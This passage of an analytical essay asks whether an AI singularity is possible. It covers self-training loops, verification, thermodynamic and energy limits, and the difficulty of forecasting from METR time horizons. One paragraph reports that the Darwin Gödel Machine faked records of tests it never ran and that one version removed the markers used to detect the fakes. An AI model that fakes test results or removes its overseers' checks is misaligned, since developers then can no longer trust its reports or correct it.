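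This does not break the data-processing inequality, since the better answers were already implicit in the model's attempts. The improvement stops once the successor gives the majority answer every time, because another vote then changes nothing. On questions that the model gets right only 40% of the time, voting lowers the success rate to 25%. Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern in other methods. Models that repeatedly criticise and revise their own answers stop improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback their revisions often make their reasoning worse.

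### How much outside data is enough?

The revised condition on outside data is easy to work through. Suppose that at each step s, starting from 1, a model's new distribution mixes outside data, P, with its own previous output:

Q(s+1) = a(s)P + [1 − a(s)]Q(s).

Step s multiplies the remaining error by 1 − a(s), where a(s) is the weight on outside data. If a(s) = 1/(s + 1), the first step leaves 1/2 of the initial error. The second leaves 2/3 of that, or 1/3 of the initial error, and the third leaves 3/4 of that, or 1/4. After n steps, 1/(n + 1) of the initial error remains, which approaches zero as n grows.

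If the weight is 1/(s + 1)², 3/4 of the initial error remains after the first step. The second step leaves 8/9 of that, or 2/3 of the initial error, and 5/8 remains after the third. After n steps, the remaining fraction is (n + 2)/(2n + 2), which never falls below one half, so half of the initial error is permanent.

| Steps | Constant weight of 10% | Weight 1/(s + 1) | Weight 1/(s + 1)² |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
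| 1 | 90% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 35% | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

As long as no step replaces everything with outside data, the error disappears exactly when the weights add up to infinity. It therefore disappears with weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but not with 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only about 0.64.

Real training also involves sampling errors. These also vanish if the number of outside examples per generation keeps growing without limit, even if their share falls. For example, if generation s uses (s + 1)² examples and 1/(s + 1) of them come from outside, generation 100 has 10,201 examples, about 101 of them from outside.

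The calculation assumes that the outside data are accurate and that what they describe doesn't change. Web text fits this assumption less well as AI writes more of it. But the result still refutes the claim that a system must fail once nearly all of its training data are artificial.

### The case for symbolic methods

If copying gives no direction, something else has to supply it. Zenil and colleagues propose "symbolic model synthesis", which means building explicit programs, equations or causal models, deriving predictions from them and testing those predictions. They have a stake in this conclusion, since Zenil helped to develop the three methods that the paper recommends, one of which runs large numbers of tiny programs and counts how often each output appears. In the first version of the paper, they described symbolic methods as the only viable path, but they accept in the revised version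 that a neural network could do the same job without a separate symbolic part.

Their experiments support the methods only in part. In one, programs saw 16 bits of a string and predicted the next 64. A small neural network trained on those 16 bits was right 54% of the time, while the best symbolic method was right 75% of the time. But the symbolic methods searched the catalogue of 11,250 possible rules used to generate the strings, which the network didn't have. The best predictions also came from weighting all the rules that fitted the data equally rather than favouring the short ones.

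Zenil and colleagues also claim that language models do not carry out Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of prediction that considers every program able to produce the data and gives shorter programs more weight. It is impossible to compute exactly. They tested 26 versions of openly available models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on streams of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and compared each model with a simple rule that predicts from how often each digit has appeared. A predictor that gives this rule a tenth of its weight can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. On their worst streams of 24 digits, the models fell between 4.5 and 128 bits behind.

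These models therefore lack a guarantee that an idealised predictor would have, at least on this unusual task. But they may not need that guarantee to improve AI. Engineers improve AI without being Solomonoff predictors, and a model that is bad at guessing random digits might still write a better training program.

### Proof checkers, tests and experiments

Zenil and colleagues call a loop closed only if nothing outside the model checks its results. They therefore do not regard AlphaZero as a counterexample to their theorem, because the rules of chess determine who has won regardless of the program's own evaluation. Their definition also excludes many of the systems that AI companies now build, so the theorem applies to few real systems.

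Proof checkers are the clearest example. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, learned by trying to prove about 80 million mathematical statements in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It learned only from the attempts that passed. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, though some took it days. The checker guarantees that a proof is valid, but not that the original problem was translated into Lean correctly.

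Running a program often shows how well it works. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system from 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, runs each version and keeps those that score best. One of its changes made an important calculation in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. Gemini models had proposed the changes, so this was literally recursive self-improvement, though a 1% gain is far too small to set off an intelligence explosion.

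Tests are easier to cheat than proof checkers. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) rewrites the code of a programming agent and tries each new version on a set of real software problems. Its success rate rose from 20% to 50%. But it sometimes faked records of tests it had never run. When its developers rewarded it for not doing this, one version removed the markers they used to detect the fakes.

This matters more as the range of tasks grows. A chess program can always be tested the same way, but a system that moves into new fields needs new tests and may have to write them itself. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system described by Zhang and colleagues, the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but each stays fixed for a period so that the agents have a stable target. One AI's evaluation of another may not be very independent. In an exploratory analysis of the 26 models, Zenil and colleagues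 found that models from the same family deviated from the ideal predictors in more similar ways (a correlation of 0.47) than models from different families (0.29).

Zhang and colleagues also apply a scale devised by Yampolskiy. At its second level, a system gets better at tasks within a fixed framework, with diminishing returns. At the third, it gets better at improving itself, so the gains could continue without a known limit. They place almost all current systems at the second level and find none that has convincingly reached the third. The obstacle they describe is that changes are hard to judge reliably, which is an engineering problem that may or may not have a solution rather than a limit proved by a theorem.

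A system has to test its answers to questions about the physical world by experiment. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. The model designed a batch of experiments, received the results and designed the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, it had reduced the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40%.

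Information theory does set a limit here that intelligence cannot remove. An experiment with two possible outcomes yields at most one bit, and yields the full bit only if both were equally likely beforehand. In the test with hidden rules, choosing the most uncertain positions cut the average number of rounds from 7.3 to 5.0. Identifying one of 11,250 equally likely rules takes about 13.5 bits, and the program had eight to begin with, so even a perfect strategy would need about five more.

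## How close are the physical limits on computation and energy?

AI systems run on hardware that turns electricity into heat. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the heat that some computations release, and the Earth can shed extra heat only by getting warmer. These limits rule out endless growth, but they matter for a near-term singularity only if growth would reach them by about 2050.

### Landauer's limit

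In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. A memory cell that may hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, leaves only one. By Boltzmann's formula, S = k ln W, the cell's entropy falls from k ln 2 to zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q adds entropy Q/T to surroundings at temperature T, so

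Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, a little above room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

Cooling a computer doesn't lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. At 30 kelvin, each erasure could release a tenth as much heat as at 300 kelvin, but a refrigerator would have to pump that heat out into a room at 300 kelvin. Even with a perfect refrigerator, the work of pumping brings the total back to kT ln 2 at room temperature.

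The limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, loses information because three different pairs of inputs give an output of 0. A NOT gate loses none, since its input can be worked out from its output. Lloyd recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how to carry out any computation in reversible steps, which keep enough information to run backwards. Computing therefore has no minimum energy in principle, but a reversible computer still has to erase its errors, and it must either store its intermediate results or take time to undo them. Engineers have built reversible circuits that give off much less heat than ordinary ones, but today's commercial AI chips do not use them.

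### How far above the limit are AI chips?

Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts, so each operation takes about 7 × 10^−13 joules. Comparing this with Landauer's limit requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, assumes about 10 for 8-bit arithmetic, because turning two 8-bit numbers into one erases 8 bits and the intermediate steps erase a few more. By the same reasoning, a 16-bit operation erases about 20 bits and needs at least 5.7 × 10^−20 joules. The H100 uses about 12 million times that minimum.

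Real circuits discard information at many intermediate steps, so 20 is a low count. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, suggest that a 16-bit multiplier might need 4,800 transistors and that about a tenth of a chip's transistors typically switch at each step. If each transistor erased one bit when it switched, the H100's energy use would be about 500,000 times the limit.

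Their main concern is a much nearer limit, which applies to CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. A transistor that switched with barely more energy than Landauer's minimum would make constant errors, so they assume that a reliable one needs between 10 and 350 times that minimum. Charging the wires between transistors also takes energy. The energy per operation is then

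E = N(e + CLV²),

where N is the number of transistors that switch, e the energy each switch takes, L the length of wire charged per switch, C the capacitance of each metre of wire, and V the voltage. With values from the middle of their ranges for a 4-bit operation, transistors and wires each account for about 5 × 10^−17 joules. Transistors that used no energy at all would therefore only halve the total.

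Ho and colleagues drew values for each quantity at random from its plausible range, and the results centred on 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. They assume a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, which puts the limit at about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction.

The efficiency of such chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, according to Ho and colleagues. At that pace, a 207-fold gain takes 21 years, so chips would reach the limit around 2043, or between 2037 and 2049 if the estimate is off by a factor of five. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, performs about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second at 1,000 watts, which narrows the gap to a factor of about 130. This limit could therefore slow progress in the near term, whereas chips would not reach Landauer's limit until the 2080s at the same pace.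 The estimate leaves out optical, analogue and reversible computers, which could pass the CMOS limit.

Lloyd asks what the laws of physics would allow a computer to do if engineering were no obstacle. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A one-kilogram, one-litre computer that turned its whole mass into usable energy could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second and store about 10^31 bits. It would be a plasma at almost 600 million kelvin. Even with only one error in every 10^10 operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

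Lloyd estimates that ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10^40 operations per second per kilogram. A server with eight H100s performs about 6 × 10^13 per kilogram. If that rate doubled every two years, it would take about 175 years to reach 10^40.

### The energy of one training run

Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, a model released in July 2025, with 246 million hours of H100 time. The energy follows from the power of each chip and three adjustments:

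246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 315 million kWh.

The factor of 2.03 allows for other hardware such as network switches, 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and 0.75 for average power being lower than peak power. Epoch AI's published figure is 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh), which is uncertain because xAI's public statements about the training were vague. A town of 4,000 Americans uses about that much energy in a year, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

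The table shows what the same number of chip-hours would take at each limit. It covers only the chips and assumes they ran at full speed and power throughout.

| Hardware | Joules per 16-bit operation | Improvement on the H100 | Energy for the training run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H100 | 7 × 10^−13 | 1 | 172 GWh |
| CMOS limit | 3.4 × 10^−15 | 207 | 0.8 GWh |
| Landauer's limit, 480 bits erased | 1.4 × 10^−18 | 510,000 | 340 kWh |
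| Landauer's limit, 20 bits erased | 5.7 × 10^−20 | 12 million | 14 kWh |

The last figure is about half of what an American household uses in a day.

### Waste heat

The world's data centres use about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 55 gigawatts (GW). *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts humanity's total energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 20,500 GW, so data centres account for roughly 0.3% of it. The sunlight that the Earth absorbs is about 6,000 times humanity's energy use and two million times that of data centres.

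Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet must radiate to space along with the heat from sunlight. Balbi and Lingam's energy balance, with present-day values for sunlight and reflection, is

238 + w = τσT⁴.

Here 238 is the absorbed sunlight in watts per square metre, w is waste heat in the same units, T is the surface temperature, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and τ accounts for the greenhouse effect. Waste heat is now about 0.04 watts per square metre, which warms the Earth by roughly 0.01°C. Greenhouse gases from human activity have almost 70 times as much effect.

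Waste heat would warm the planet by 1°C if energy use were about 80 times today's, and by 10°C if it were about 870 times today's. How soon that happens depends on the growth rate:

| Yearly growth in energy use | Years to 1°C of warming | Years to 10°C |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 440 | 680 |
| 2% | 220 | 340 |
| 10% | 46 | 71 |
| 30% | 17 | 26 |

Balbi and Lingam expect an Earth-like planet to become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if its energy use grows by 1% a year. They quote the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who warned in 1969, when energy use was growing much faster, that the heat people produce would rival that of sunlight in under 200 years.

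The limit is centuries away only if energy use grows slowly. If the power used by data centres doubled every year from 55 GW, their waste heat alone would warm the planet by 1°C in about 15 years. An intelligence explosion that depended on ever more energy would reach this limit within decades unless it moved into space.

The amount of heat added also depends on the energy source. Wind and hydroelectric power add no heat directly, and solar panels add only the extra sunlight they absorb compared with the surface beneath them. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, panels that reflect 10% of sunlight, on a planet that otherwise reflects 30%, add 0.22 watts of heat for each watt they absorb. If they turn a fifth of what they absorb into electricity, they add about 1.1 watts of heat per watt of electricity. A gas power station that is 50% efficient adds 2 watts, once the electricity has also turned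 into heat.

### What holds back growth in 2026?

Companies that build data centres face other obstacles long before they heat the planet. As of mid-2026, AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide. Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If such trends continue, AI data centres in the United States could need 100 GW by 2030, not far below the average of 120 GW that all American industry used in 2025.

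Grid connections have been a bottleneck, so companies have installed gas turbines beside their data centres. xAI did this and brought a 140 MW data centre into operation in 122 days. Data centres could also help by using less power at times of peak demand. According to Ostrovsky, the US grid would have 76 GW to spare if they cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% in this way. By 2030 a single training run might need 10 GW, more than the largest American power station can supply, but developers could spread it over several sites linked by fibre-optic cable.

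Ostrovsky expects the power supply to keep up because electricity is cheap compared with the hardware it runs. Ho and colleagues compare the two for the H100, which sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. With the overheads in the Grok 4 calculation, one gigawatt can run about 590,000 H100s, which would cost $18 billion at that price. Chips for 100 GW would cost $1.8 trillion, excluding buildings and power stations, and investors would have to believe that AI will earn this back.

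Memory chips are also scarce. Fetching one bit from a computer's main memory takes over 30 times as much energy as a 16-bit calculation, according to Ho and colleagues' figures, so AI chips need fast memory placed right beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it, and the largest, SK Hynix, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its output for 2026. New memory factories take years to build. Unlike physical limits, shortages like these can ease as higher prices encourage companies to produce more, but they can still delay growth for years.

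### When do caps exclude an infinity?

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, work out when limits on resources exclude a finite-time singularity. They start from the inequality

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ(t),

where I is the capability of an AI system. The second factor, φ(t), is the rate at which the hardware can process information. Whichever is tightest out of power, memory bandwidth and input/output bandwidth determines it, and Landauer's limit converts power into a maximum number of bit erasures per second. New data has to arrive through the same input channels, so a cap on bandwidth caps the supply of data as well. The first factor, Φ(I), describes how much more a capable system gains from each unit of processing.

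Dividing by Φ(I) and adding up over time gives

∫ dI/Φ(I) ≤ ∫ φ(t) dt.

If power and bandwidth have caps, the right-hand side is finite at every date. This rules out a finite-time singularity if Φ grows at most in proportion to I, because the left-hand side would then have to become infinite for I to become infinite. If Φ grows as I², the left-hand side stays finite even as I goes to infinity, so the caps don't rule out a singularity.

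Suppose that φ stays at 0.2 a year and I starts at 1. The fastest growth the inequality allows is exponential if Φ(I) = I, but hyperbolic if Φ(I) = I², in which case I becomes infinite after five years on hardware that never grows. A cap on power therefore doesn't rule out a singularity in this framework. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms could produce one even if resources are frozen.

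A simpler argument does rule out infinite capability. Lloyd's limits imply that any computer of finite size and energy has finite memory. It can therefore hold only a finite number of programs, and one of them must be the best, so its capability is finite.

Jafari and colleagues also propose a test for runaway growth. They estimate an exponent, p, which is the percentage rise in the speed of improvement for each 1% rise in capability, and treat a value that stays above 1 as a warning. But p depends on where the capability scale starts, although they claim that shifting the scale makes no difference. If capability starts at 1 and grows exponentially, p is 1. If 10 points are added to every score, p starts at 11 for the same progress and falls towards 1 only as the scores rise.

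Another problem with its recommended scale is that scores cannot become infinite, however capable AI becomes. The scale measures how far a model's errors have fallen towards an irreducible minimum. If a reference model's error is ten times that minimum, no later model can score more than ln 10, or about 2.3, above it.

### How much room is left?

Even if computing power cannot become infinite, it could still increase by a very large amount. Forethought estimates the possible increase in effective compute, which counts better software as extra computing power. Better software could raise it about 10^12-fold, and better chips about 10^6-fold if they approach Landauer's limit. Making more chips could multiply it by another 10^5 using energy captured on Earth, for a total increase of about 10^23. Capturing all the Sun's output would multiply that total by a further 10^9.

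The figures for software and energy look generous. The software figure starts from a hypothetical model trained with 10^29 operations, 100,000 times as many as Forethought attributes to a human lifetime of learning. It then multiplies that by 10^4 to 10^10 to allow for methods of learning better than the brain's. But Ostrovsky puts recent training runs at around 10^26 operations, and starting from there, the same reasoning gives a factor of 10^6 to 10^12. The energy figure assumes that people capture 3,000 times as much energy as they use today, about half of all the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

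A much more cautious calculation still leaves room for AI's computing power to grow roughly 14,000-fold. It assumes that software never improves, that chips stop at the CMOS limit, and that AI takes no more than a tenth of the world's present energy use. If AI now draws 30 GW and runs on chips like the H100, its power use could rise about 70-fold and its efficiency about 200-fold.

The world's stock of AI computing power has been doubling every seven months. At that pace, a 14,000-fold rise would take eight years. Physical limits could therefore end the present trend in hardware in the 2030s. AI might have changed a great deal by then, depending on what the extra computing power achieved and whether research ran into the other bottlenecks described earlier.

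## Can a curve that will level off be told from one that will not?

Growth in computing power must eventually level off because of physical limits, but knowing this is not enough to predict when. Modis and Kurzweil both try to estimate from past data how much growth is left. This is difficult because a curve with a ceiling looks almost exactly like one without a ceiling until it has risen much of the way there.

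### How long a ceiling stays hidden

Far below its ceiling, the logistic curve K/(1 + Be^(−at)) nearly matches the exponential (K/B)e^(at). Dividing the exponential by the logistic gives

exponential ÷ logistic = 1 + e^(at)/B = 1/(1 − p),

where p is the fraction of the ceiling that the logistic has reached.

| Fraction of ceiling reached | Exponential ÷ logistic | Growth rate, as a share of the original | Original doubling times left until the midpoint |
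|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1.01 | 99% | 6.6 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 90% | 3.2 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 75% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | 10% | passed |

If each measurement has an error of about 10%, the gap between the exponential and the curve that levels off is no larger than the noise at a tenth of the ceiling. In practice the ceiling takes longer to detect, because a forecaster has to estimate the exponential from the same data, and a slightly lower growth rate hides part of the gap. Little time is then left, since a quantity that originally doubled every four months would go from a tenth of its ceiling to half in about 13 months.

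Looking for a fall in the growth rate helps only a little. Two measurements one doubling apart, each with a 10% error, give a growth rate uncertain by about 20%. That is precise enough to detect a halving but not a 10% fall.

Epidemics are a practical example because the total number of infections often follows a logistic curve. In *Limits of Predicting Epidemic Outbreaks*, Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem added tiny random errors to an exact logistic curve and repeated the simulation 10,000 times to see how widely the estimated date of the peak varied. They concluded that a curve can fit the data so far and still predict poorly, and that no choice of algorithm fixes this.

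### Errors in fitted ceilings

Modis has studied this problem more thoroughly than most of his critics. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, made some 35,000 fits to simulated data with added noise. Because they knew the true curve in each case, they could measure how far the fitted ceiling was from the real one. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling will be less than 20%, with 90% confidence. (Modis later gave the confidence as 95%.)

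When less of the curve has been observed, its ceiling and growth rate become hard to estimate separately. In Debecker and Modis's simulations, lowering the fitted growth rate by about a tenth could double the fitted ceiling.

The rule applies only to data that follow a logistic curve, so it cannot establish that a ceiling exists. A forecaster must also know that the data cover half the curve, which depends on the ceiling's height. Modis's milestones are also not precise enough for the rule, since his latest fit missed one recent wait by far more than 10%.

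Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, adds that every fitting program tends to set the ceiling too low. He compensates by trying several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, which he considered within the expected error.

One of Modis's examples was much further off. He thought that Microsoft might have filled about half of its niche by 2007, and preferred a fit in which its quarterly revenue would rise and fall along a bell curve. Microsoft's yearly revenue instead grew from $51 billion in 2007 to $282 billion in 2025, more than tripling after inflation. Modis had allowed for an exception if Microsoft changed so much that it became in effect a different species, and its move into cloud computing might qualify. But if a company can escape its ceiling by changing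 its business, predicting its revenue from the curve also requires predicting whether it will make such a change.

Modis also says a logistic forecast holds only under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that occurred during the period covered by the data. He gives nuclear war as an example of something that would invalidate it. Machines that do research would be equally new, so by his rule they would be a reason to doubt his forecast of a decline.

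### One S-curve after another

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. In his 2001 essay on the law of accelerating returns, he argues that when one approach nears its limits, the pressure to find another increases, and a new S-curve begins. His main evidence is that the amount of computing $1,000 could buy kept rising during the twentieth century as electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By his estimate, that amount doubled every three years until 1950, every two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and then every year.

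So the end of Moore's law would not by itself end progress in computing. But Kurzweil's forecast depends on new technologies continuing to arrive on time, each with enough room for growth. His series contains four transitions from one technology to the next. If we treat them as four successes in a row and assume nothing else about the odds, a formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a 5/6 chance that the next transition will succeed and a 1/2 chance that the next five all will.

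Even that may be generous, because Kurzweil chose computing after it had succeeded. Jets raised the cruising speed of airliners well above that of propeller aircraft, and Concorde then more than doubled it. Airlines retired Concorde in 2003, and today's airliners fly no faster than the jets of the 1960s.

The acceleration in Kurzweil's series has not clearly continued either. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI found in 2022 that the calculations per second a dollar could buy on graphics chips had doubled only about every 2.5 years since 2006. AI chips have also become faster by using numbers with fewer digits, so this figure understates progress in AI hardware.

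Modis also believes in chains of S-curves. In his 2007 article, he calculates that one process succeeds another most smoothly when the new one is 3% complete and the old one about 90%. By then the old process is growing at only a tenth of its original rate, so a slowdown can precede a new rise as easily as a permanent halt. He and Kurzweil disagree about the larger curve that the chain forms.

The first technology in a series can be consistent with exponential growth, growth that reaches infinity in a finite time, or growth that levels off. Suppose the first technology multiplies performance by ten over 20 years. If every later technology does the same, performance grows exponentially. If each later technology also multiplies performance by ten but takes half as long as the one before, performance reaches infinity 40 years after the start. If each later technology multiplies performance by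 only the square root of the previous multiple (10, then 3.2, then 1.8), performance never exceeds 100 times its starting level, however many technologies follow.

### METR's time horizons

AI offers unusually rapid data on which to test these ideas. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI model completes half the time. METR runs each model several times on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits

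chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length, h the horizon and β how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. On the same fitted curve, it would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of little more than an hour. This S-shaped curve relates success to task length for one model and puts no ceiling on later models.

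The horizon is not the length of time an AI system can work alone. In January, METR (2026) published a warning against this misreading by one of the original METR study's main authors, who also thought many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in the same month and recalculated the trend.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
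|---|---:|---:|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first figure in the last column uses old estimates for the earliest models. The shorter doubling times in later periods could reflect a smooth acceleration, as on a hyperbola, or a single step up around 2024 followed by steady exponential growth. Changing the tasks also shortened the most recent doubling time by almost a fifth, even though the AI models were the same.

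In March 2026, METR (2026) explained that it had just corrected its fitting method, which had penalised steep curves. The penalty made the fitted curves too shallow and inflated the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Other choices change the estimates even more. Leaving out tasks that METR has published lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7. If a model had the same results as Opus 4.6 on longer tasks but never failed one shorter than 15 minutes, the method would estimate its horizon at only 9 hours, because the fitted curve would fall more steeply.

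Errors like these matter less for the overall rate than for the shape of the curve. A fall from 12 hours to 7 equals only two or three months of progress at recent rates. But a single model's horizon is often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, which is as large as the gap between an exponential and a logistic that has reached its midpoint.

METR also had too few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 made their progress. The enlarged set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

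METR responded on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates public models on work relevant to AI research. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and is now about a working week for the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

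A doubling time of 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay written after the January update, had given the same annual figure but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argues that AI companies could quickly expand reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, while this training took up little of their computing budget. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The November figure shows no slowdown yet, but a trend fitted over several years would hardly reveal one that had just begun.

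METR found in 2025 that an exponential fitted its time-horizon data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected a logistic curve because it had seen no sign of slowing, and because small changes in early data would produce "wildly different asymptotes". The sensitivity to early data is a sound reason, but the lack of slowing is evidence only against a ceiling near today's horizons, not against a much higher one. The data are also compatible with a hyperbola that reaches infinity many years from now, because such a curve looks nearly exponential until it gets closer to that date.

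Progress on these tasks may not carry over to other work. In the November study, AI models designed evaluations, but METR staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks with clear right answers. He reports that the length of OpenAI's own research tasks that its models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. Progress on real work could therefore be following a different curve from progress on benchmarks.

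### Percentages and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Scores on most benchmarks level off however fast AI improves, because no model can score above 100%. Suppose that a model's ability rises by 15 points every year for ever, and that its score on a benchmark is

1/(1 + e^(−0.2(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability and D the benchmark's difficulty. If D is 150, a model with an ability of 135 scores 5%. A year later the score is 50%, then 95%, then 99.8%. The chart shows a perfect S-curve even though the model's ability never slows down.

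The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is designed to avoid this problem. Epoch AI uses a formula of this kind to estimate model abilities and benchmark difficulties together. When models master the easier benchmarks, harder ones can extend the scale. A steady rise in the index means the odds of success on a given benchmark multiply by the same factor each year.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The leading score went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. These scores fit a straight line since 2024, which has no ceiling and no date at which it becomes infinite. They also fit the early or middle part of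 an S-curve, but do not yet show where that curve would level off.

The choice of models can change the apparent trend, as it did when METR found that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled. TheZvi notes that someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after it. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. But those models are also the newest points on the chart, where a hyperbola, a one-off step and a temporary burst are hardest to tell apart.

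METR's horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, the ECI compares how models perform on tests, and Kurzweil's price series tracks how much computing a dollar buys. None of them measures complexity, so even a clear bend in one of these curves would not confirm Modis's peak in complexity. An AI system could become more capable while its design became simpler, and a society could become more complex without better AI.

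### Forecasts

The main forecasts of AI progress use different methods and give very different dates. The AI Futures Project starts from trends such as METR's and models how AI might speed up its own development. In its first scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), AI takes over coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

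A calculation shows how much such forecasts depend on the curve. Forecasters working with the AI Futures model have used a horizon of 125 years of human work as the threshold for a fully automated coder. The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, and counts a working year as 2,000 hours. It uses the 50% horizon throughout and is not the project's own forecast.

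| Growth after November 2026 | Horizon in November 2027 | Reaches 125 working years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every doubling takes 3.6 months | 400 hours | 2030 |
| Each doubling is 10% quicker than the last | 580 hours | 2029 |
| Each doubling is 10% slower than the last | 320 hours | 2033 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 10 working years | 395 hours | never |

In the second row, the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. Yet after a year, all four horizons lie within a factor of two of one another, which is about the uncertainty METR reports for a single model. The exponential and the logistic differ by only 2%. Measuring several models would reduce the random error, but it would not reduce errors that affect them all, such as a poor estimate of how long the hardest tasks take people.

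Metaculus is a website that combines many people's predictions, and its forecasters decide for themselves how to weigh trends and obstacles. In July 2026, it forecast "weakly general AI" for August 2028 (based on about 1,800 forecasters) and the first general AI system for October 2032 (about 1,900).

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a fixed panel of AI experts and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median estimate of an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

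These dates differ in large part because they are for different events. An automated coder could exist long before AI meets the institute's definition, which requires it to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Metaculus criteria are easier to meet. None of the three is a forecast of when technological change will become too fast to foresee.

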